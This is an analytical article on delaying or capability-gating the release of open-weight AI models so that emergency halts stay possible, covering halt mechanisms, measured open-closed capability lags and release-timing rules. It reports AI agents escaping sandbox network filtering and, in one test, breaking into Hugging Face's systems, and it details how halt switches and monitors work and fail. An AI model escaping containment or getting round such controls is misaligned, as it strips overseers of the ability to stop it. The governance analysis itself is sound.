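# Delayed and capability-gated release of open-weight AI models as a way to keep an emergency halt possible

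## What an emergency halt can reach before and after weights are published

Delayed release means that an AI developer publishes a model some time after finishing it. Capability-gated release means that the developer publishes a model only if the model's abilities stay below a threshold, which may be fixed or may move with the abilities of rival models. Both policies affect whether anyone could still stop a model that turned out to be dangerous, because nobody can take back a published model.

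A model's weights are the learned numbers that make up the trained model, stored as files. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run the model and alter it through further training, known as fine-tuning. With a closed model, people can only send requests to servers run by the developer or a licensed host and receive answers, while the files stay on those servers. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes access as a spectrum from systems for a company's internal use, through hosted services, to unrestricted release of weights, data and code. For a halt,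 the boundary that matters is the point where the weights become downloadable.

### Stopping a closed model

An emergency halt is a deliberate stop to the running or training of AI systems judged dangerous. While a model is closed, its developer can end a job or withdraw a service, the data center operator can cut off the machines, and a government can order either of them to act.

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that works through a task on its own using software tools) was training on search problems in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the internet. It found a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, an alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then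 have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it traced the cause and added two independent layers of blocking. The company describes the episode in *Managing frontier AI risk*, a document of 18 November that a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), covers in detail.

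This was the company's second pause in two months. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, had announced a two-week stop to reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on the latest models it planned to deploy. In July, several of its models had escaped their controls during a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Early evidence also suggested that a forthcoming model might reach the top category of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

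In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a faster switch, a central system that tracks research jobs and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the mechanism. A job must obtain authorization each time it requests output from a model. To stop the job, the monitoring system sends its identifier to Control Room, and the software that serves the model rejects the job's next request. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent authorizations. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software rejects all requests that depend on it until service returns. The switch works even if a researcher has not written a stop function into a program. It covers all research jobs on OpenAI's frontier (most capable) models, including unreleased ones. OpenAI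 has separate arrangements for taking down the services it sells.

The thirty-five seconds run from the order to the stop and leave out the time people need to recognize a problem and decide to act, so a quick switch shortens only one part of a halt. In September, hours passed between the alert and the manual stop, even though OpenAI had written in August that, for its most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. The slow stop still succeeded because the weights were running on machines where OpenAI could stop them. Large models run across data centers in many countries, and as Stan notes, a company may not control all of them, so a halt requires every copy to be held by someone who will carry out the order.

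Governments can use the same dependence. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to halt running AI systems, describes how the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive suspending access to two of Anthropic's models for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It also contested the directive, arguing in part that other public models offered comparable capability. Halting one model achieves little if people can still get comparable capability another way, and this objection applies especially to open weights.

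The legal power to order such a halt is less settled than the technical means. Executive Order 14,409, which the president signed a week before the directive, recognizes risks from frontier models and agents but does not specify who may order a deployment halted. One bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give that power to the Homeland Security secretary; another, the AI Emergency Button Act, would leave it with the companies. All of these arrangements depend on a company still being able to shut the model down.

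### What publication changes

If OpenAI had published the weights of its September model a month before the agent escaped, staff could still have ended their own training run, but they could not have stopped any copy that others had downloaded.

Once weights are published, people download the files, keep them on their own disks and upload them to other sites. The developer can take down its original page, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, finds no way to roll back all existing copies, since a determined person can find one that somebody has stored or rehosted. *The Closing Window* calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem, so even a government that persuaded every known holder to erase the files could not check that they had done so.

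When a developer publishes a model's weights, most of the safeguards are not included. OpenAI relies on four layers of protection: alignment, which means training the model to behave as its developer intends; limits on the files, tools and networks it can touch; filters that block dangerous requests and actions; and monitoring, with staff ready to intervene. Only alignment is in the weights, and, as Zhang observes, whoever holds the weights can fine-tune safety behavior away or add harmful abilities. The other three layers consist of software and people around the model, which a downloader does not receive. A conscientious downloader could rebuild them, but OpenAI estimates that its monitoring alone takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use.

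The developer also loses the ability to monitor users and cut off their access. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a hosted interface, where the provider can identify users, limit their requests and block them at any time, with a model on private hardware, which outsiders can monitor poorly or not at all. The host of a closed model can also install a fix for everyone at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it cannot guarantee anyone will adopt it, and the faulty version stays in circulation. OpenAI learned of its September incident because it was monitoring its own traffic. No one can monitor all use of a published model from one place, so the first sign that a halt is needed may be the damage itself.

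After a model's weights are published, a halt order can stop the model only on hosts that obey the order. A commercial cloud company in the country that issues the order would probably comply. A private owner of hardware that can run the model might not, and a host abroad might have no duty to.

How much such an order could still accomplish is disputed. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concedes that open weights make shutdown harder but argues that releasing them does not spread the capability widely, because running a large model at scale takes specialized equipment that most actors cannot afford and that sits mostly in central clusters. Authorities could act on those clusters. Solaiman and colleagues give prices from early 2025 that help test this argument. Running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at reduced numerical precision took at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which cost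 about $200,000, and DeepSeek v3 needed eight of the newer H200s, at about $256,000, not counting servers in either case. Smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning model ran on a single processor, and the smallest ran on a personal computer.

Those sums shut out most individuals, but not a mid-sized company, a well-funded criminal group or a state agency, and renting costs far less up front than buying. The argument from hardware therefore holds only for some dangers. OpenAI has set 10,000 agents to work together on one mathematical problem, and an operation of that size needs a large cluster that an inspector could find and an operator could shut down. But a danger that needs only a few copies of the model, such as help with a single attack, can come from one unmonitored rack of machines. Large clusters may not stay necessary either. The same paper warns that fully decentralized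 networks, in which many small computers share the work of running a model, would leave no obvious point of intervention.

Some critics of restriction start from the same physical facts. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares weights to encryption software rather than to centrifuges, because files, unlike machinery, travel instantly, and concludes that governments should regulate the hardware. It argues that closing access to weights without other measures pushes users toward less visible and less governed systems. This is a strong objection to a permanent ban that stands alone, but a weaker one to a delay, which leaves hardware controls available and gives a government more time to build them. *The Closing Window* also cautions against relying on hardware controls alone, because restraining the use of a finished model is much harder than restraining the training of a new one.

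### The haltable window

The time between when a capability first appears in a closed model and when it first appears in published weights can be called its haltable window. During this window, a halt that binds a handful of companies can take the capability out of use. Afterward, a halt has to rely on controls on hardware and the cooperation of hosts.

The window opens when the capability first exists, which may be well before the public hears of it. The model that carried out most of the July break-in at Hugging Face was an internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so counting from public launch dates would start too late or never start. The window closes when any developer publishes weights with the capability, however careful the others have been. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the lead of the best closed models over the best open ones at less than a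 year on prominent benchmarks, which gives a rough idea of the window's length.

Rules for timing publication fall into four types. Under a fixed delay, a developer publishes the weights a set time after finishing the model or first offering it. Under a successor rule, it publishes them once it has a stronger model. A relative threshold permits release based on how the model compares with the best open or closed models available at the time. A capability ceiling keeps weights private above a fixed level of dangerous ability, whatever other models can do. Only a ceiling can keep a model within reach of an emergency halt indefinitely, because the other rules allow publication once enough time has passed or other models have improved.

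### Three reasons for holding weights back

A developer may withhold weights to keep a halt possible, to give defenders time, or to protect its business. Policies adopted for these different reasons can look the same to outsiders for months before they require different decisions.

Keeping a halt possible is discussed as a goal mostly in governance research. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists limits on the open release of models with high-risk capabilities, along with protecting weights from theft and building models that run only on particular hardware. It argues that once powerful weights reach the public or malicious actors, preventing their use becomes very difficult. On this reasoning, a delay has value only if someone uses it to find out whether the model needs to be stopped, because publication ends the option of a halt as completely after six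 months as after one day.

Delaying publication also gives defenders time to prepare, though this reason for waiting lasts only until their defenses are ready. A model that can find flaws in software helps both attackers and the people who repair the software, and the repairers benefit from having it first. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper of October 2026, calls the present a "defender's window" and urges governments to equip defenders before offensive abilities become widely available. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) applies similar reasoning to publication. The company, which itself publishes open-weight models, proposes widening access in stages, for example through monitored interfaces and vetted defenders, and holds that a model too risky to publish today can become less risky as circumstances change.

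A company can have commercial reasons to delay publishing a model's weights, even if it doesn't think the model is dangerous. If it sells access to its best model, it would face competing hosts the day it published the weights. It gives up much less by publishing a model its customers have already moved on from. A delay made for this reason ends when the model stops earning money, which may be before or after anyone understands the risks.

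Most published policies justify delayed or gated release as a way to give defenders time or, more broadly, to limit misuse. Zhang found that nearly all frontier developers' safety policies set their triggers for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which are harms that people do with a model. Loss of control, where the model itself acts against its operators' wishes, also affects some release decisions. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, had Apollo Research, an outside group, test its Inkling model for scheming and sabotage before publishing it. But the company's case for staged release rests on misuse and the readiness of defenders. Extending that case to emergency halts only partly works, because patching software protects against an attacker who uses last year's model but doesn't restore the developer's ability to switch that model off.

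## How long the window lasts

If t_closed(x) and t_open(x) are the dates on which a capability x first appears in a closed model and in published weights, its haltable window is

W(x) = t_open(x) − t_closed(x)

Only part of that time is usable. Someone has to discover the capability and recognize the danger, someone has to decide on a halt, and the companies and data centers that run the model have to carry it out. The usable part is

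U(x) = W(x) − (time to detect + time to decide + time to carry out)

If U(x) is positive, the halt takes effect that long before the weights are published. If it is zero or negative, the weights are public by the time the halt takes effect.

A six-month window can easily leave nothing. Suppose a company finishes a model with capability x on 1 January, and another developer publishes weights with the same capability on 1 July. The company's own tests miss x. Customers come across it after launch, and outside evaluators confirm it in mid-March, two and a half months in. The government then spends another two and a half months settling which agency may order a halt, answering the company's objections and extending the order to rivals whose closed models have caught up. Carrying out the order takes a further month, because licensed hosts in several countries run copies and their customers need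 time to switch. The halt takes effect on 1 July, the day the weights appear:

U(x) = 6 − 2.5 − 2.5 − 1 = 0

With a seven-month window the same timetable would leave a month, and with a four-month window the halt would come two months late.

The durations in this example are invented. A company acting alone on its own machines can move much faster, as OpenAI did in September, but taking a capability out of use requires reaching every company that has it. In the example, detection and decision take up most of the time.

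### Earlier accounts of the interval

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that a dangerous capability stays with a few developers for a limited time because the cost of training falls. In its model, cheaper chips and better training methods have two effects. Reaching a given performance takes less money each year, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance each year, so the biggest spenders keep moving ahead (the performance effect). *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) had earlier described the same two effects for training data.

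Suppose capability x appears once performance passes a certain threshold. The developer with the largest budget passes it first, a mid-sized company later and an individual last. The gaps between them depend on how unequal their budgets are and how fast costs fall. Pilz and colleagues cite an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost halved about every 6.3 months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would reach the threshold about 21 months after the leader. Image classifiers are a poor guide to today's models, but the example illustrates the delay that disappears when a developer publishes a model with x, because others no longer have to wait until they can afford to train one.

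Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors a "critical period". They would use it mainly to build society's resilience, through regulation and defenses such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. This period starts at discovery, so it can be shorter than W(x). They also warn that some dangerous abilities may be discovered only after a model is widely available.

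Their paper also considers models that nobody can control. If a leading developer correctly judges a model uncontrollable and shelves it, falling costs still let more developers build one like it. The paper argues that a joint pause probably works only while few developers have the capability, and that a long pause would need global coordination and strict oversight of computing power. So even a timely halt can lose its effect as more developers reach x.

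Later writers focused on how to use the interval. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue that controlling which systems people build and how those systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They urge societies to reduce the harm a given capability causes at a given level of spread.

Helen Toner's 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between when experts can clearly forecast a dangerous capability and when that capability is widely available. Toner wants to use this time to build defenses against misuse, for example by helping operators of power grids and other infrastructure rework their security, or stockpiling protective equipment against pandemics. She opposes trying to keep a capability out of circulation indefinitely, because the cost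 of replicating it keeps falling and enforcement would have to become increasingly invasive. But she supports temporary delay and considers the existing lag between private frontier models and open equivalents valuable.

Toner excludes loss of control from the argument and is much less confident that adaptation would help there, since people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. But the essay's point that the buffer can begin before the capability exists also applies to emergency halts. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. A forecast does not lengthen W(x), but it lets evaluators prepare the right test and lets a government decide in advance which result triggers a halt and who orders it. If that preparation cut detection and decision to half a month each in the example above, four of the six months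 would remain.

### Measured lags

In most published measurements of the lag, testers score an open-weight model, find the closed models that reached about the same score earlier, and count the time between the releases. This method can measure a window only after it has closed, so nobody yet knows how long the window will last for capabilities that only the newest closed models have.

The most detailed measurement is of hacking ability, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested in frontier models since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading open models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

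The lower end of the new range comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. They run from problems for a technically minded beginner to a few requiring ten or more years of experience. Each model got five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models of February at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

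The upper end comes from simulated computer networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. Taking over one of these, a corporate network of about 20 machines, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model just under seven months older. V4-Pro fell short of a closed model seven months older that had not been at the frontier. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the real lag may be slightly shorter.

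AISI declined to predict whether open models would match the jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had shown in April. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on software flaws) from start to finish on its own. By August, Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building such exploits. The window for this important ability, from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the publication of GLM-5.3's weights, lasted about four months.

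Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer figure for the same model. On the research group Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, GLM-5.3 scores where the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. The two figures are compatible because the four months refer to a single ability, while the index combines many results into one score, so a model can trail on the index and still have the one ability that makes a halt urgent.

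The estimate can also depend on the date from which the lag is counted back. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the 23 October issue of Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, compare the best open model with the closed models of "6-7 months ago", which literally means late March or April. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August would point to January or February. A lag measured to the present day, unlike one measured to a release date, grows until the next strong open model comes out.

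Measured lags in general ability have mostly been shorter. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI estimated an average of three months in October 2025. In May 2026 it put the average since January at four months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, dated 3 December. It places Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days (about three months) behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days (about six months) behind. The shorter lag matters more for a halt because the first adequate open model ends the window.

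These averages hide considerable uncertainty about individual models. Epoch scored Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, at 151.6 points, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That interval contains the scores of both GPT-5, released by OpenAI the previous August, and GPT-5.5, which came out three days after Kimi K2.6. Judging by the index alone, Kimi K2.6 could have been level with the frontier or more than eight months behind it.

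### Why the lag depends on the capability

The lag differs between domains partly because computers can check answers more easily in some than in others. Epoch AI found that recent progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes it easier to train models by trial and reward. Developers of open models can use the same method, so they will probably follow quickly on short, checkable tasks and more slowly on long ones with many decisions. The lags AISI found, four months on short tasks and nearly seven on simulated networks, fit that pattern.

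Automatic checking does not fully explain the gap between open and closed models. A program can verify whether an exploit works, yet Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed the leading US models by a wide margin when AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine. The Decoder, which reported the results, said Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2. CAISI had earlier judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, though well below the strongest closed US models.

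Another explanation is timing. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue that the gap moves in cycles. A leading company finds a new way of training and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. The gap would therefore be widest just after a jump, as it was in hacking after April 2026. They divide the history of language models into three eras, compare open and closed models on the benchmarks typical of each, and find that open models caught up with the closed model that started each era in half the time it had taken in the era before. Three eras are few data points for a trend, and Epoch's general average rose from three months to four while AISI's hacking lag shrank.

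Anyone planning a halt therefore needs to know the lag for the particular capability they fear. AISI cautions that its results support no inference about abilities other than hacking, so they do not give the lag for an ability such as evading shutdown. An average over many benchmarks does not give it either.

### Time that only the developer can see

Lags measured from release dates also leave out the time a model spends in internal use. If a company uses a model internally for three months before launch, and open models match it four months after launch, outsiders record a lag of four months, but W(x) is seven months. The true window is therefore longer than the measured lag, but during the extra months only the company knows that the window has opened. The company can halt the model during that time, but a government cannot begin to decide whether to act until the company discloses what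 the model can do.

Giving outside evaluators access helps only partly. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation organization METR examined internal evidence of how fast Anthropic's AI research was moving. METR published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. The redaction is sensible for preserving the lag, since details that help a rival catch up bring t_open(x) forward, but it also leaves the public unable to work out how long the window is. To get around this conflict, Pilz and colleagues suggest requiring the largest developers to share information about their models with selected government bodies.

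### When progress speeds up

METR measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need and set at the point where the model succeeds half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated for METR that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. If the pace holds, then during a six-month delay the frontier's task length grows by a factor of

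2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2

If a developer finishes a model that can handle eight-hour tasks and publishes it six months later, the best models by then would handle tasks of about 25 hours.

AISI has made similar estimates for hacking tasks, with a stricter standard of 80% success. It estimated the doubling time at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The table applies the same formula to all three estimates.

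| Doubling time of task length | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, hacking, November 2025) | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 4.7 months (AISI, hacking, February 2026) | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 5.9 times |
| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 10.1 times |

The doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change in either direction would put the six-month growth between about 2.9 and 3.6 times. The task lengths of individual models were much less certain. The analysis also could not rule out that better-qualified people attempted the harder tasks, which would bias the doubling time.

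The same 3.2-fold increase in task length can mean different increases in difficulty, depending on the starting length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the AI systems. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes therefore added much less difficulty than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rose fairly steadily each time task length was multiplied by the same factor, so this variation matters less for models that already work on tasks of many hours.

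This growth helps a defender who has access to the newer models, but it does not make the older model easier to halt, because a published model keeps every capability it had when its developer finished it. Faster progress also means that new decisions arise before earlier ones are settled. A government that takes six months to decide about one capability will by then face models that handle tasks three times as long, perhaps with new capabilities whose own windows have already started.

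A gap that stays fixed in capability, meanwhile, gets shorter in months. If open models can handle tasks 1/k as long as those the best closed models can handle, they need log2(k) doublings to catch up with where the closed models stand today:

W = doubling time × log2(k)

A fourfold gap is two doublings, so the window lasts 16 months if the doubling time is 8 months, 9.4 months if it is 4.7, and 7.2 months if it is 3.6. As progress accelerates, a rule that sets a delay in months therefore produces a larger capability gap, while a rule that requires a fixed capability gap shortens the developer's wait.

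The formula uses the open models' doubling time because they are the ones catching up. If closed and open developers speed up together, windows shrink as calculated. If only the closed companies speed up, the distance grows and the windows for new capabilities may get longer. There is some reason to expect the second outcome, since companies with the strongest internal models are the first to get AI's help with research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's assessment that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase. Yet AISI found the hacking lag narrowing even as frontier models improved rapidly up to February 2026, which suggests that open developers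 had been more than keeping pace, at least in hacking.

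## Waiting before release: fixed delays and publishing superseded models

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can wait until a set date, under a fixed delay, or until it has a stronger model, under a successor rule. Neither rule depends on what the unreleased model can do. The value of the wait for an emergency halt depends on how long it lasts, who can extend it and what evidence would lead them to do so.

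### What starts each clock and who can stop it

The starting date of a calendar delay can matter as much as its length. If a company with a six-month rule finishes training a model on 1 January and opens hosted access on 1 April, it would publish the weights on 1 July if it counts from the end of training, or on 1 October if it counts from the launch. Customers and outside evaluators would have three months with the model before publication in the first case and six in the second. Outsiders can also check a delay that is counted from the launch, but not one counted from the end of training, because only the company knows when training finished.

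The company also has to say which version of the model the delay applies to. Developers often keep training a model after launch, so tests of the version on sale may not apply to the weights they eventually publish.

A successor clock starts when the developer has a stronger model, which could mean that it has trained one, uses one internally or sells one. A developer that counts internal models may already have a successor on the day it launches a model, and could then publish the launched model's weights at once. If it counts only models on sale, the wait lasts as long as the gap between its launches, which shrinks as development speeds up.

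When the rule is voluntary, only the developer can be sure of postponing a release, whether it is due after a fixed delay or once a newer model supersedes the old one. Evaluators can publish a warning, and a government can step in if it has the legal power. A dangerous test result or an unfinished test would be a good reason to extend a fixed delay. A rule that releases superseded models also needs to allow extensions, because an older model loses none of its abilities when a newer one arrives.

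### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-generating model with 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), but published only a version with 124 million. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million on 20 August and the full model on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement.

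In February, OpenAI promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months. This was the only date it set in advance, and it left OpenAI free to decide then whether to release a larger version. Each published version provided evidence about the next size up before OpenAI had committed to releasing it.

By November, OpenAI's research partners at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of text from the model. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter one. OpenAI treated the small increase over the 774-million-parameter version as a reason to publish the full model. A team at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognized about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.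 OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Staged release works best for harms that grow gradually with a model's size, because tests of the smaller versions would not reveal an ability that appears only in the largest. Others could also build the model themselves. In August 2019, two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own replica of the full GPT-2 model, 75 days before OpenAI published the original. After that, OpenAI's delay could no longer keep the capability out of circulation. OpenAI used a capability test instead of staged release for its next open-weight language model, gpt-oss, in 2025.

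### The comparison with software flaws

Computer security has long used fixed delays before publishing software flaws. *Thoughts on open source AI*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, describes the practice and discusses how far it applies to open weights. Someone who finds a flaw in widely used software first tells the people who can repair it and sets a deadline, which gives them a reason to hurry. After the deadline, the finder may publish the details, including working attack code. When Google broke SHA-1, a function that many systems used to check that data had not changed, it gave people 90 days to stop using it.

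The post proposes a similar procedure for open weights, but without the deadline. Evaluators would first look for serious new harms, using every tool a downloader would have, including fine-tuning and access to the best closed model. They would disclose what they found, and the developer would work with others on defenses, such as software that detects AI-written phishing messages or stricter screening of DNA orders. The developer could publish only after someone had certified that society could withstand the model, even if that took a decade. If evaluators found no significant new harms, as the post expects for Meta's Llama 2, the developer could publish immediately.

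Removing the deadline also removes the pressure on defenders, who could block publication by putting off repairs forever. The post suggests fining companies that neglect the work but does not settle who would do the certifying. It also concedes that if dangerous abilities arrive faster than defenses, the procedure amounts to a ban on open models "with extra steps".

The post's author endorses the argument only about 50%, mainly because evaluators might miss something. Downloaders far outnumber evaluators and may have equally good tools. A model that is harmless today could also become dangerous when combined with a closed model released a few months later. One commenter adds that advances in fine-tuning or in the software around a model could give published weights abilities that nobody found beforehand. Another replies that developers have now seen enough of these gains to estimate their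 size and leave a safety margin.

Another reply predicts that people would argue four years is surely enough to carry out a biodefense plan, then push for release four years later even though the plan was clearly not in place. The replies also criticize the post's opening illustration, in which open models always trail closed ones by two years. They object that if a closed model acquired a dangerous biological ability, society would have two years to prepare whether or not that was realistic, and would face the same problem with every later danger.

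These objections are stronger for weights than for software. Publishing weights on a deadline exposes everything the model can do, including abilities nobody has looked for, rather than a single flaw. Software users who miss a deadline can still install the repair a week late, but the developer can't repair copies of the weights that people have already downloaded. A rule could still hurry evaluators and officials by setting a date by which they must decide, and keep the weights private if they miss it. OpenAI's six-month review of GPT-2 worked roughly this way.

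### Whether a mandatory delay would produce worse models

If a government required every developer to wait, competition might undo the benefit. Qi (2026) argues this in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, using a game between two companies that start developing a model at the same time. Longer development makes a model better and less harmful, with diminishing returns, but the company that releases first wins more than half the market. Each company therefore wants to release slightly before the other, and both end up releasing earlier than would be best for society.

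Qi then adds a compulsory wait of length Δ between the announcement of a finished model and its release, and assumes that development stops at the announcement. Qi concludes that the companies would announce earlier by exactly the length of the wait:

announcement = t* − Δ

release = t*

Customers would get the model on the same day as without the rule, but it would be less developed. In Qi's numerical example, t* is 0.38 and the wait is half that. Social welfare, the model's value minus its harm, falls from −0.587 to −1.144.

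The algebra in the paper's appendix does not support this conclusion. A company that announces at time a earns

e^(−r(a+Δ)) × v(q(a)) × s

where r is the rate at which it discounts future income, v(q(a)) is the value of the model at the quality it had reached by the announcement, and s is the company's market share. Without the rule, a company that released at time a would earn e^(−ra) × v(q(a)) × s. The wait multiplies every payoff by the same factor, e^(−rΔ), whether the company leads or follows. When a company compares leading with following, the factor cancels out, and the comparison is the same as before. Both companies therefore announce at t*, the moment when they would otherwise have released, and release at t* + Δ with the same quality. With Qi's numbers, welfare would move from −0.587 to about −0.576, a slight improvement, because the harm comes later.

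The assumption that development stops during the wait also fits open weights poorly. Qi assumes that a regulator reviews a frozen version, as in drug approval, and concedes that a delay improves the model if work continues. In practice, work does continue. Meta, for example, gave its largest open model extra safety training before publishing it in October 2026. A company waiting to publish weights can also sell hosted access, so it can keep the advantage of being first.

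Qi's model also assumes that harm always falls as quality rises. This assumption fits a product that makes fewer mistakes the longer its developer works on it, but not abilities such as breaking into networks or evading shutdown, which may grow with further development and are the most likely reasons for a halt.

Qi's concern about early announcements still applies if a rule starts the waiting period at the announcement and lets development continue. A company could then announce a rough early version and publish a much stronger one when the period ended. To prevent this, the rule could start the waiting period when evaluators receive the exact files that the company intends to publish. Extra safety training would then restart the period unless the rule made an exception for it, perhaps by requiring a shorter round of new tests instead.

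### Kimi K3's eleven days

The Beijing company Moonshot AI opened hosted access to Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. It published them on that date, as *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reported the next day. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026). For the 11 days before the weights were published, outsiders could use Kimi K3 while Moonshot could still withdraw it.

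The British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking ability during part of that time. They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the launch and four days before the weights came out. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, which the strongest closed models achieved for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

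On the simulated corporate network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading US models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. Four closed models had completed it in earlier tests, the best two in six and seven out of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a route open. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

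Governments therefore learned only four days before publication that an ability previously confined to a few closed models was about to become available for download, though it was still unreliable in this model. Detection had taken seven of the 11 days, which left four to decide on a halt and carry it out. OpenAI's pause in September alone lasted 11 days, and the company was investigating its own model on its own machines.

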